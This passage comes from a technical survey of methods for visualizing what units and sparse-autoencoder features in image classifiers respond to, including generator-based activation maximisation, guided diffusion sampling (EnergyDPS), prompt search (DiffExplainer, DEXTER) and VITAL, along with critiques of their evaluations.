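where c is a code of 4,096 numbers and aᵢ is again the activation of the chosen unit. At each step, the computer decodes c into an image, feeds the image to the network under study, and calculates how each number in the code would have to change to increase aᵢ. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

The unit can be in any layer, not just the one that G inverts, or in another network, because the search measures its activation on the finished image. This measurement also serves as the round-trip check, at least for the chosen unit. When a hand-made feature map is decoded instead, a unit with a high activation in the map may not have one when the network processes the resulting image.

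Two restrictions keep the code near the range of real photographs. The penalty λ‖c‖, with λ = 0.005, favours codes with a small norm. Each number in the code must also stay between zero and a limit of three standard deviations, which Nguyen and colleagues calculated from validation photographs. They call this limit a "primitive prior" and report that it improved the images substantially. But it treats every number separately, so it allows combinations of values that are each ordinary but never occur together.

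Codes from the first layer of 4,096 units gave the most coherent objects, even though inverses for early layers reconstruct photographs best. Codes from convolutional layers gave images full of repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code affects only a small patch. The patches already fit together when the code comes from a photograph, but a search that starts from nothing has to coordinate them, and no single number determines, for example, whether the picture contains one robin or four. They add that convolutional codes may also be harder to search because they contain more values.

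For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues compared their images with ones from an earlier pixel-by-pixel search. The two methods often indicated the same feature for a unit, and the generator produced more realistic colours and textures, except for human and animal faces, which it drew badly. Nguyen's team also examined units in a network trained to recognise types of scene. Other researchers had already slid a patch over photographs to find the regions where covering the image lowered each unit's activation, and had asked people to describe those regions. The generated images fitted the descriptions, and in one case they revealed that a unit for television screens also responds to people on television. These comparisons rest on visual judgement. Nguyen's team also chose the penalty, the step size and the number of steps by looking for the best pictures, and found no correlation between how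 strongly an image activates a unit and how recognisable it is.

### Does the picture come from the unit or the generator?

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new networks, each with 2,000 categories. Half the categories contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half contained altered copies. They made the copies for one network by cutting each photograph into quarters and shuffling them, for another by swapping the colour channels, and for the third by blurring the photographs. They then used the same generator as before, which had learned only from normal photographs, to search for images for the new output units.

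The images for the altered categories showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those for the ordinary categories mostly did not. The generator can therefore depart from its training photographs when a unit responds to something unlike them, so a coherent object in an image is some evidence that the unit responds to coherent objects. The test is less informative about finer details, because a generator that can draw a blurred dog could still add grass that the unit ignores.

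Another experiment tested whether odd-looking images were failures of the generator. The image for a dog breed, for example, often showed patches of fur instead of a whole dog. For five such categories, Nguyen and colleagues moved all the photographs that showed the complete object in a standard view into new categories and trained another network. The new output units produced images of an entire school bus and of a terrier standing on its feet. Such views had made up only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 4% of the Irish terriers, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird for which the method produces good images. The fur patches therefore probably reflected what the original unit had learned fairly accurately.

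The generator works less well for other kinds of network. Image quality was lower for units in GoogLeNet, and lower still for units in a 50-layer ResNet, though both networks were trained on the same photographs. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because these networks differ from the one the generator inverts or because their depth makes the search harder.

### Adding a prior over codes

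The search usually produces nearly the same picture wherever it starts. For the "cardoon" output, it gives a close-up of one or a few thistle-like cardoon flowers against a green background, much like the nine real photographs that activate the output most strongly. A random selection of cardoon photographs is far more varied.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, sample many codes instead of searching for one best code. Their rule has the same form as the one for pixels in the 2019 survey:

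c ← c + ε₁ ∇ log p(unit i | G(c)) + ε₂ (R(c) − c) + noise.

In the ε₂ term, R is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore codes after someone has added random noise to them. It has to learn which codes are likely, and the difference R(c) − c points from the current code towards a likelier one. For a well-trained R and a small amount of noise with variance σ²,

(R(c) − c) / σ² ≈ ∇ log p(c).

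In the example with two units, the steepest increase in probability at (5, 1) lowers the first unit by 5 for every 4 it raises the second. If the other term holds the first unit at 5, the second rises to 4.2. A learned prior thus moves the missing activations towards their conditional mean without anyone calculating a covariance matrix, and it also adds the tall grass to the image.

Using a separate seven-layer autoencoder for R gave images much like the earlier ones. The best version has no separate autoencoder. It decodes c into an image, feeds the image back through AlexNet, and uses the resulting code as R(c). Each step pulls c towards R(c). Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly a denoising autoencoder, because they trained G without noise, but G turned out to be robust to noise anyway.

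The prior needs only a tiny weight, ε₂, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 0.00001, with ε₁ at 1. With ε₂ at zero, the procedure stays at one image, and with a large ε₂ it drifts through generic pictures that have little to do with the chosen category.

They applied the method to a channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that earlier work had identified as a face detector. They ran ten chains of 200 steps each and kept only the samples that activated the unit strongly enough. These included human faces from various angles, masks and dog faces, as well as houses with windows resembling eye sockets and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. "Face detector" is a reasonable label for this unit, but nobody would expect the houses from it.

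"Strongly enough" here refers to a probability of at least 0.97, which compares the unit with the other channels at the same position:

p = exp(aᵢ) / [ exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … ].

With a single competitor, this requires a lead of about 3.5. In the two-unit example, the combination (5, 1) has a probability of 0.98 and passes, while (5, 4.2) has a probability of 0.69 and fails, so the condition conflicts with the prior. The conflict is probably mild in practice, because activations in this layer can exceed 100, which makes a lead of 3.5 easy to reach.

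The samples are still less varied than photographs. For category outputs, the *Plug & Play* paper measured the structural similarity between pairs of images from the same category, where a lower score means more variety. The average was 0.23 for generated images and 0.10 for real ones. A standard classifier recognised the intended category in 59.6% of the generated images and 76.1% of the photographs. The unit may still respond to kinds of images that are missing from the samples.

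### Sampling images at a chosen activation

Both methods push the unit towards high activations, although most photographs that activate it do so moderately. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, choose a range of activations instead. They define the inverse set of a unit as all natural-looking images x for which

z₁ ≤ aᵢ(x) ≤ z₂,

and try to cover this set with images that are as different from one another as possible. Using the same generator as Nguyen and colleagues, they maximise

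Σ ‖E(G(cⱼ)) − E(G(cₖ))‖²

over all pairs of codes, on the condition that every image stays within the range. E is AlexNet up to its first layer of 4,096, so the distances compare what the images show, and a slight shift in the pixels makes little difference.

Optimising 500 images at once would take too much memory, so Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán begin with ten random codes and move them until all ten images fall within the range, which takes about four minutes. They then take single steps that push the images away from each other and from the previous ones, while a penalty pushes them back if they leave the range. Each step yields up to ten new images, and about 85 steps produced the remaining 490.

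The feature distances were also needed to avoid unrealistic images. When Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán maximised the distances between the codes directly, some numbers in the codes became extremely large or small, and the images had big white spots and hardly looked natural. All of these images still had the required activation. Only the way the search chose the rest of the code had changed, which shows fairly directly that the missing activations can ruin a picture.

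Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán applied the method to apparently the same face channel, which they number 197 because they count from one. Samples with activations between 170 and 200 were mostly human faces, while furry dog faces appeared between 260 and 300. A researcher might therefore call the unit a human-face detector or a dog-face detector, depending on which range they examined. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that the unit prefers faces with fur. They may be right, but the generator could also contribute to the result, since a closely related one drew faces badly. A simple check would be to measure the unit's activation directly on photographs of human and dog faces.

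On the network's "volcano" output, higher ranges gave more lava and smoke, and some samples showed lava flowing through water but no volcano. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán also report that their images vary more than those from the *Plug & Play* method, with an average distance between images of 5.58 against 4.82 for volcanoes, and similar gaps for two other categories. However, they measure this distance with E, which their own method maximises, so the comparison favours their method.

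The method also accepts conditions on several units at once. In one test, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán required a high activation from the face channel and a moderate one from the "toilet paper" output, and got images with a face in the middle. Such conditions could help separate units whose activations are correlated. A researcher could set a striped-fur unit to 5 and a tall-grass unit near 1, then check whether the generator can produce a natural image that meets both conditions. If it can, the image shows what activates the first unit without the second. If it can't, such images may not exist, or the generator may just be unable to produce them.

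### One picture for each facet

Sampling produces hundreds of pictures that the researcher must then sort. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues instead sort real photographs first, then make one picture for each group. For a hidden unit, they take the 1,000 validation images, or patches of them, that activate it most, and record the layer's activations for each. They reduce each image's activations to 50 numbers and then to two, so that similar images lie close together on a map, and divide the map into clusters. They then average the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre and start activation maximisation from this blurry average.

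This method searches over pixels instead of using an inverse, but it handles the missing activations in a related way. The search starts from the average image of one group and mostly keeps its overall colours and layout. For the "bell pepper" output, one starting image leads to a single red pepper on white and another to green peppers on the plant. Without such a start, different parts of the image can become fragments of different peppers.

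Neurons in the first two layers of the AlexNet copy showed no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the pictures for a single neuron differed from one another, at first in rotation and colour, and in later layers in the number and kind of objects. One neuron in the first 4,096-neuron layer gave a picture that combined a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated it most strongly also included whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may respond to "something underwater". They couldn't rule out that the clusters were too coarse to separate turtles from divers, and two other visualisation methods didn't settle the question.

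The search can end on a different subject from the one it started with. For one unit, searches that started from an average of photocopiers and an average of trucks both produced a yellow dog. For the "bell pepper" output, an average of stuffed peppers became whole peppers. This could mean that stuffing doesn't affect the unit, or that whole peppers are so common in the training photographs that the search tends to produce them. Nguyen and colleagues have to choose the number of clusters by hand, usually ten for category outputs, so the number of pictures doesn't show how many different things a unit responds to.

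### Changing one feature of a real image

A real photograph can supply all the missing activations. The researcher records the activations it produces, changes one of them, decodes the original and changed sets, and compares the two pictures. Changing a chosen unit like this is a form of steering. The original combination of activations is known to be possible because a real image produced it, but the changed combination may not be.

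*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) does this with CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, here a list of 1,280 numbers. Daujotas trained an SAE on the embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The SAE had 163,840 features, but only about 58,000 were ever active. For the inverse, Daujotas used Kandinsky 2.2, an existing diffusion model that generates images from CLIP embeddings.

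The SAE doesn't rebuild embeddings perfectly, and decoding the rebuilt versions gave worse pictures. Daujotas therefore adds the error h − ĥ back after changing a feature. If dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes to the rebuilt embedding, and the feature changes from fᵢ to fᵢ′, the result is

h′ = h + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ.

The rest of the SAE cancels out, so the edit moves the photograph's embedding along a single direction. All other features keep their original values, including those that would normally change with feature i.

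To compare features, Daujotas applies each one to the same neutral template image and calls the result the feature's icon. One icon shows the template's subject being held, another shows it turned into an American robin, and a third shows three of it. A person judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen icons clearly displayed the intended change. This is encouraging, but recognising an expected change is easier than working out from the picture what the feature does. Some features, mainly those for text and fine compression artefacts, left the template almost unchanged.

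Daujotas also gave the language model Gemini each feature's icon and the photographs that activate the feature most, and asked it for labels. The reviewer rated 63% of a sample of 200 labels as good or great. Because Gemini had both the icons and the photographs, this figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

An icon shows what a feature causes Kandinsky to draw, which may differ from what activates the feature. The SAE's encoder determines when feature i is active, while the edit uses the decoder direction dᵢ. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* reports that for many features, the icon matches what activates the feature. Feeding feature i's icon back through CLIP and the SAE would test this for that feature, since feature i should be highly active if the two match.

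The follow-up, Daujotas's *Case Study* (2024), uses a new SAE in which about 60 features are active for the average image. Several of them often represent almost the same thing, such as different aspects of a cat. Daujotas groups features with similar directions and changes each group as a whole, which makes edits easier to control. This is much like moving the second unit to 4.2 along with the first. The edit becomes more complete, but nobody can attribute the result to one feature.

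An edited picture also can't show whether CLIP itself uses a feature. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tests this more directly by suppressing selected SAE features inside the network and measuring its performance. Suppression made CLIP more resistant to typographic attacks, in which misleading text in a picture causes a wrong classification, and it worked best in the middle layers. The method uses no decoder, so the result doesn't depend on what a diffusion model draws.

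### FeatInv-Viz

With CLIP embeddings, the edited picture can differ from the original anywhere, and it is up to the viewer to spot the changes. Neukirch and colleagues use FeatInv to produce a map of them, in a method called FeatInv-Viz. It starts with a way of splitting a feature map φ into components:

φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + … .

In their example, each component belongs to a linear subspace (a group of directions in the space of channel values), and a final component contains whatever the subspaces leave out. The same procedure would work for a single channel, whose component would contain that channel's activations and zeros everywhere else.

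To visualise component k, they reduce it to 25% of its size and keep the others as they are:

φ′ = φ − 0.75 · φₖ.

FeatInv then decodes φ and φ′ with the same random seed, so that both images develop from the same initial noise. With different seeds, the two pictures would differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the component. At each pixel, the size of the change is

Δ = √[ (r − r′)² + (g − g′)² + (b − b′)² ],

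where r, g and b are the colour values in the first image and r′, g′ and b′ those in the second. Neukirch and colleagues repeat this with five seeds and take the median at every pixel. The median matters because a diffusion model can turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in one of its images. If the five changes at some pixel are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.60, their mean is 0.22 but their median is only 0.05. A change has to appear with at least three of the five seeds to show up on the map.

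They demonstrate the method on ConvNeXt's feature maps for photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird. They had divided the feature space into three subspaces. In the maps, one appears to represent sky and background, another the bird's head and breast, and the third branches and leaves. The maps are 256 by 256 pixels and follow the outlines of objects much more closely than maps made the usual way, by enlarging the coarse grid of activations to the size of the photograph.

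However, the map shows only where the picture changes and by how much. If the bird's head turns from blue to brown, the map may look the same as if the head had disappeared, so the researcher still has to look at the pairs of images. It is also unclear how well the method would work for one channel. Suppose that a channel accounts for 10% of the squared length of the activation vector at some position, which would be a lot. Reducing that channel's activation to 25% of its original value turns the vector by about 14 degrees, but the activations of FeatInv's images for ConvNeXt typically differ from their target by about 52 degrees. Using the same seed for both images helps only if the inverse makes roughly the same error in each, and comparing results across the five seeds can't reveal an error that occurs every time.

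### Why reducing works better than increasing

Neukirch and colleagues report that decreasing a component worked better than increasing it. They conjecture that increasing a component can make the activations larger than any in FeatInv's training data.

The two-unit example partly supports this. A photograph with activations of 3 and 2.6 is at a distance of 2 from the mean. Reducing the first activation to 25% of its value, or 0.75, raises the distance to 3.0, while doubling it to 6 raises the distance to 6.4. Reduction is safer here, but it also makes the combination less typical, because the second unit stays high without the first.

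Another experiment by Neukirch and colleagues suggests that size isn't the only problem. They mixed the feature maps of two photographs in different proportions and decoded the mixtures. The activations of the resulting image usually matched the mixture worst when the proportions were equal. The average of two lists of activations never has a larger norm than the larger of the two, so excessive size can't explain this. More likely, the average of two photographs' feature maps is often one that no natural image produces. They conclude that using edited feature maps reliably would require a way to detect the ones the inverse can't handle.

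Daujotas set a feature to 7.5 times the highest activation found in any of the embeddings, and most of the resulting icons still look coherent, which seems to contradict the conjecture. The two systems are hard to compare, because Daujotas's changes a direction in a single embedding and FeatInv changes a whole feature map. Kandinsky may also handle extreme inputs better. A coherent picture is weak evidence that the input was reasonable, as the natural-looking images from FeatInv's pooled features already showed.

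Reduction can only remove what a photograph already contains, so it reveals nothing about a unit that is inactive in that photograph. A researcher studying the striped-fur channel would have to find a photograph with striped fur before reduction could show the stripes fading.

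## How does guided generation make images for a unit, and what does the generator add?

FeatInv needs a new inverse for each layer of each classifier, and it can fail on feature maps that no photograph produces. Guided generation avoids both problems because it never decodes the unit's layer. It produces a candidate image, runs it through the network being studied, and uses the activations to improve it. Nguyen and colleagues used this approach in 2016, but their generator was a trained inverse. Newer methods take their image prior from a general-purpose diffusion model or directly from photographs.

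Whatever the prior's source, researchers must choose how far an image may depart from ordinary photographs to reach a higher activation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) define this trade-off exactly in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their definition helps explain why one unit can yield very different pictures.

### The trade-off between prior and activation

Let p(x) be the probability that a generator produces image x when nobody guides it. We want another distribution, q(x), whose images have a mean activation of at least m for unit i, but which otherwise differs from p as little as possible. Zhou and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

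KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log q(x) − log p(x) ],

where E_q stands for the average over images drawn from q. The divergence is zero if q and p are the same, and infinite if q produces images that p never does.

The best q multiplies the prior by an exponential factor:

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(β aᵢ(x)) / Z.

Here β sets the strength of the guidance, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why nothing does better, solve this formula for log p(x) and substitute the result into the definition of the divergence. For any distribution q, this gives

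KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β E_q[aᵢ] − log Z.

We choose β so that the mean activation under q_β is exactly m. Any other q that meets the requirement has a mean activation of at least m, so its middle term is at least as large as that of q_β. Its first term is positive, while that of q_β is zero, so q is further from p than q_β is.

Suppose a unit activates at 10 for a texture and 6 for a photograph of a dog, and the prior gives the texture a weight of 0.001 and the photograph a weight of 0.1.

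| β | Texture: 0.001 · exp(10β) | Dog: 0.1 · exp(6β) | More likely image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 | dog, by 100 to 1 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 40.3 | dog, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 485,165 | 16,275 | texture, by 30 to 1 |

The unit is the same in every row. A researcher who generated images at β = 1 might call it a dog detector, and one who used β = 2 might call it a texture detector. The change happens at

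β = log(0.1 / 0.001) / (10 − 6) ≈ 1.15.

If the generator produced the texture a thousand times less often, the change would come at β = 2.88. No amount of guidance would reveal a texture that the generator never produced.

Zhou and colleagues report a similar change for an SAE feature in DINOv3, a self-supervised vision network. Images generated at low activations mostly show green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a ball. Images generated at high activations consistently contain a tennis ball, but their surroundings vary more. The label "tennis ball" would describe the high-activation images well but omit the court-like surfaces seen at low activations.

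Under this formula, guided sampling draws images from q_β, whereas ordinary activation maximisation returns only the image with the highest combined score. In high-dimensional spaces, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical sample. For example, the most probable point of a standard normal distribution is its centre, but in 154,587 dimensions, the number of pixel values in an AlexNet input, nearly all samples lie about 393 units from it. Even a perfect search can therefore return an image unlike typical samples from q_β.

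Researchers often use a cutoff instead of exponential weights, keeping only images whose activation exceeds a threshold. The closest distribution to p that satisfies the cutoff is p restricted to the images that pass. When strong activations are rare, most of those images barely pass, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove many images. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on points in a plane, drawn from four clusters, with an artificial activation. With both tuned to a mean activation of 7, the cutoff moved 62% of the prior's probability elsewhere, while exponential weighting moved 51%.

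This advantage is partly true by definition, because Zhou and colleagues define an interpretable distribution as one close to natural images, and q_β is the closest one at a given mean activation. This doesn't show whether people understand its images better, and they acknowledge that realism and interpretability aren't the same.

### Searching for a prompt

A text-to-image diffusion model already contains a prior, and its prompt provides a simple way to steer it. DiffExplainer keeps Stable Diffusion frozen and searches for

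c* = arg max over c of E[ aᵢ(x) ],

where c is a prompt and the average is over the images x that it produces. The prompt begins with ordinary words such as "photo of" and continues with a few soft tokens, which are vectors that take the place of words but need not correspond to any. The search adjusts the soft tokens in the same way as Nguyen and colleagues adjusted their code. The images look realistic, but nobody can read the finished prompt.

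*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a prompt made of real words. It gives a sentence with gaps to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. On its own, BERT would choose whatever words usually fit, so DEXTER puts learned vectors in front of the sentence. These vectors are the only part of the system that changes during the search.

For each gap, BERT scores every word in its vocabulary. Gumbel-softmax then picks one word in a way that still lets the computer calculate how a small change in the scores would affect the result. Stable Diffusion turns the completed sentence into an image, which goes to the classifier. The search minimises −aᵢ for a hidden unit, or −log aᵢ if the unit outputs the probability of a category.

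In early experiments, the signal that travelled back through the classifier and the diffusion model was too weak for the search to converge. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a shorter path. For each gap, DEXTER records the word with the best average activation so far and trains the vectors to make BERT predict it. Averaging over all of a word's trials keeps a single image with unusually high activation from promoting an irrelevant word.

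DEXTER then uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to describe the generated images and write an explanation of the classifier's behaviour, including possible biases. Carnemolla and colleagues evaluated it on ImageNet features that other researchers had marked as relevant or spurious, on two datasets of faces, and on Waterbirds, where land birds tend to appear against land backgrounds and water birds against water.

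They also asked 100 people to compare images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heat maps showing which regions of real photographs the classifier attends to. Participants favoured DEXTER for similarity of meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour. They answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The differences were statistically significant (p = 0.032) and are what the designs would suggest. DEXTER uses words, which fix the kind of object but leave much of its appearance to Stable Diffusion, while DiffExplainer uses soft tokens, which can specify an appearance that has no name.

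Carnemolla and colleagues describe DEXTER as data-free because it doesn't need the classifier's training data. However, Stable Diffusion and BERT both learned from large datasets. If the search selects the word "boat", Stable Diffusion will usually draw water around the boat, and the vision-language model may report that the classifier associates boats with water. To check this, a researcher would have to generate boats on dry land and measure the activation again.

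### Guiding the diffusion model directly

EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, does without a prompt. It uses a diffusion model of ImageNet photographs that takes no text and tries to sample from q_β. At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts the clean image x̂₀ hidden behind the noise. EnergyDPS runs this prediction through the network under study and shifts the image in the direction that would increase the unit's activation:

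x ← x′ + ζ β ∇aᵢ(x̂₀).

Here x′ is the result of the ordinary denoising step, ζ is a step size, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the current noisy image. Neither network needs further training, so the same diffusion model works for every unit whose activation has such a gradient.

The rule is only an approximation, because a noisy image could have come from many different clean ones. Exact sampling from q_β would add the direction of steepest increase of

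log E[ exp(β aᵢ(x₀)) | x ],

an average over all the clean images x₀ that could lie behind the noisy image x. EnergyDPS replaces this with β aᵢ(x̂₀), the activation for a single prediction that is itself an average, and in the early steps a blurry one. Suppose that half the possible clean images show striped fur and have an activation of 10, the other half have an activation of 0, and the blur between them has an activation of 1. With β = 1, the exact expression is 9.3 and the approximation is 1.

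Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact sampler draws from q_β and present EnergyDPS as a practical substitute. Learning the exact correction would require a separate predictor for each feature and guidance strength, which would take a lot of computation for thousands of features. They also turn the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap. This is equivalent to replacing aᵢ(x) in the formula with the smaller of aᵢ(x) and the cap, so the images come from a somewhat different distribution than q_β.

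The main experiment uses a convolutional version of DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues trained an SAE variant on one of its middle layers, using a million ImageNet photographs and allowing 64 active features at each position. For each feature, they combined the activations over the 16 by 16 positions into one number, weighting the maximum 30% and the mean 70%. They then generated images for 100 random features that reach high activations.

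The comparison methods included DiffExplainer and MACO, a form of activation maximisation that fixes how much coarse and fine detail an image contains and searches only over how the details line up. Zhou and colleagues tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic estimates of image quality. People also looked at four images for each feature, without knowing which method had made them, and rated how clearly the images shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4.

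| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

Only four people gave ratings, and they disagreed widely. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. The individual scores average 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. These averages don't match the published means, and they reverse the order of MACO and DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS ranks first in both sets of averages and in two language models' ratings of the same images.

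These ratings measure whether four pictures have something recognisable in common, which need not be what the feature responds to. Four sharp photographs of dogs would score highly for almost any feature. Because all three methods reach similar activations, the results support the narrower conclusion that EnergyDPS produces clearer pictures at a given activation.

EnergyDPS gave less coherent results for neurons than for SAE features. GPT-5.4 scored the images for 100 random neurons at 2.24 on average, with 28% above 2.5. For the SAE features, the average was 2.90, with 74% above 2.5. Samples from q_β for a polysemantic neuron may show different things, so a low score for a shared concept may be accurate.

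Zhou and colleagues also measured how far guidance moves the images from the prior, using KID, which compares two sets of images much as FID does. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart. For one feature, guided sets with mean activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2 were 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 away from an unguided set. As the theory predicts, images with higher activations are further from what the diffusion model produces without guidance.

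Each image took 96 seconds to generate on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Zhou and colleagues report 4,252 seconds for finding the ImageNet photographs that most activate a feature. That figure includes a full scan of the dataset for one search, but a single scan can record the activations of every feature, so the time per feature could be far lower.

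### Does a prompt lose information?

Zhou and colleagues argue that prompts are a bottleneck for visual features in DiffExplainer and DEXTER. In their view, prompts mainly describe things that have names, but many SAE features respond to fine visual details that have no name. The best distribution q_β may therefore be one that no prompt can produce.

Their theorem follows from the same identity as before. Let q be the distribution of images from some prompt, with a mean activation of at least m. Then

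KL(q‖p) − KL(q_β‖p) ≥ KL(q‖q_β).

The left side is the extra distance from the prior from using this prompt instead of q_β. It is at least as large as the right side, which is the distance between the prompt's images and the ideal ones. If some prompt produces exactly q_β, both the right side and the loss are zero. The theorem shows that restricting the search to prompts can't improve the result, which is true of any restriction. Experiments are needed to measure how much worse the result is in practice.

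The experimental evidence against using real words is striking but limited to one feature, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes. The best image that Zhou and colleagues obtained for it with DEXTER had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

The activations don't support the claim for soft tokens. DiffExplainer reached a mean activation of 15.34 over the 100 features, close to the 16.20 of EnergyDPS, and on the wing-like feature its activation was higher, at 16.53 against 15.81, so the prompts did find images that activate the features. The objection to DiffExplainer is that these images often look quite different from both the most activating photographs and the images that other methods produce.

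That difference could come from the diffusion model instead of the prompt. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues think the comparison disadvantages EnergyDPS because Stable Diffusion is the stronger model. But the SAE and the most activating photographs also came from ImageNet, so a generator trained on ImageNet would tend to produce images that resemble those photographs, with or without a prompt. A fair test would compare soft tokens with direct guidance using the same diffusion model. Using a few real words probably loses information about some features, but it remains unproven that using soft tokens does too.

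### Matching the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) begins with reference photographs and uses no generator. For a category output, the references are 50 random training images of that category. For a hidden unit, the method cuts the training images into patches and keeps the 50 that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

The search then adjusts the pixels of a random image, as in activation maximisation, but it doesn't try to raise the unit's activation. It tries to give the image the same distribution of activations as the references, channel by channel, in several layers. Suppose that a channel has only three positions, with activations of 3, 0 and 1 in the generated image. In the references, the activations sorted from lowest to highest average 0, 2 and 5. VITAL matches them by rank, so the targets for the three positions are 5,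 0 and 2, and the loss is

[ (3 − 5)² + (0 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² ] / 3 = 5/3.

The total loss adds up such terms over channels and layers, together with small penalties for noise and extreme pixel values.

This prevents the repeated patterns common in activation maximisation. If a striped texture covers the whole image, the striped-fur channel is high everywhere, and the loss pulls most of those activations down unless the references are equally full of stripes. But because each position keeps its rank, the references determine how much of each activation there should be, but not where. Görgün and colleagues report that local details get lost and complex scenes such as an ambulance are hard to recognise.

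If most reference patches for the striped-fur channel contain the tall grass around the tigers, matching their statistics would also put grass into the image. For hidden units in VITAL, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit before matching. They calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the unit's activation and works backwards, dividing it among units in earlier layers according to their contributions. In one example, the chosen unit responds to ears. One earlier channel is active on the ears and another on the background, but only the first has high relevance.

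Grass would then remain if the striped-fur channel uses it and disappear otherwise. This is a better way to choose the other activations than moving them to their conditional means, because it separates what contributes to the activation from what merely occurs with striped fur, though only as accurately as the relevance scores allow.

Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL on five ImageNet classifiers, with three images for each of the 1,000 categories. They checked whether the classifier assigned each image to the intended category, and whether CLIP, a different network, matched the image to the category's name. The table gives the percentage of images that passed.

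| Network | Same classifier: MACO | Same classifier: VITAL | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

CLIP recognised the VITAL images for ViT-L-16 more often than it recognised real photographs. This may be because each VITAL image combines the statistics of 50 photographs, so it can be more typical of the category than any one of them. The comparison with MACO is uneven, because VITAL receives 50 example photographs of the category and MACO has only the classifier.

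For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues compared the generated images with the 50 photographs that most activate each of 90 ResNet50 neurons. On average, a VITAL image had a 0.56 chance of activating the neuron more strongly than a random one of these photographs, compared with 0.26 for a MACO image. This is a good result for VITAL, which doesn't directly optimise for high activation. MACO does, so its low score is surprising. One possible reason is that MACO optimises random crops of the image, while the test may use the whole image.

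The user study had 58 participants and three tasks. In the first, participants saw an image for a category output and the category's name, and rated from 1 to 5 how well they matched. In the second, they rated how well an image for a hidden neuron matched the photograph crops that activate it most. In the third, they described an image without any hint, and a language model measured how close the description was to the correct category name. VITAL did best in all three. Görgün and colleagues report that it received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 in the rating tasks. In the description task, the similarity at the 5th percentile was about 0.5 for VITAL and 0.25 for the other methods.

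The description task is the strongest evidence, because participants had to recognise the subject themselves. But it covered only category outputs, where a correct answer exists. For hidden neurons, the study measured resemblance to strongly activating crops, and VITAL builds its images from the statistics of such crops. A high rating therefore shows that the search worked as designed, but not that the neuron responds to what the crops share. Participants also had little confidence in some of the images for hidden neurons.

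### How much of the image comes from the prior?

The references act as VITAL's prior, and corrupting them can change how the generated images look in ways that a researcher who checks only the classifier's category would miss. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, the heaviest corruption reduced the share of images that CLIP recognised from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended category.

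The VITAL image for the "agaric" output, which stands for a kind of mushroom, shows the whole mushroom when made without relevance scores, but mainly the cap and its colour when made with them. Görgün and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the cap and its colour, and that the stem makes the image easier for people to understand but less faithful to the classifier. If they are right, the stem came from the reference photographs.

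Zhou and colleagues changed EnergyDPS's prior more drastically by using a diffusion model trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. The average QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they conclude that a narrow prior can distort the images. The model trained on faces still scored higher than MACO and DiffExplainer. A generator trained only on faces is unlikely to show what a feature for mesh or candles responds to, so its higher score also suggests that QualiCLIP mostly measures how good a picture looks.

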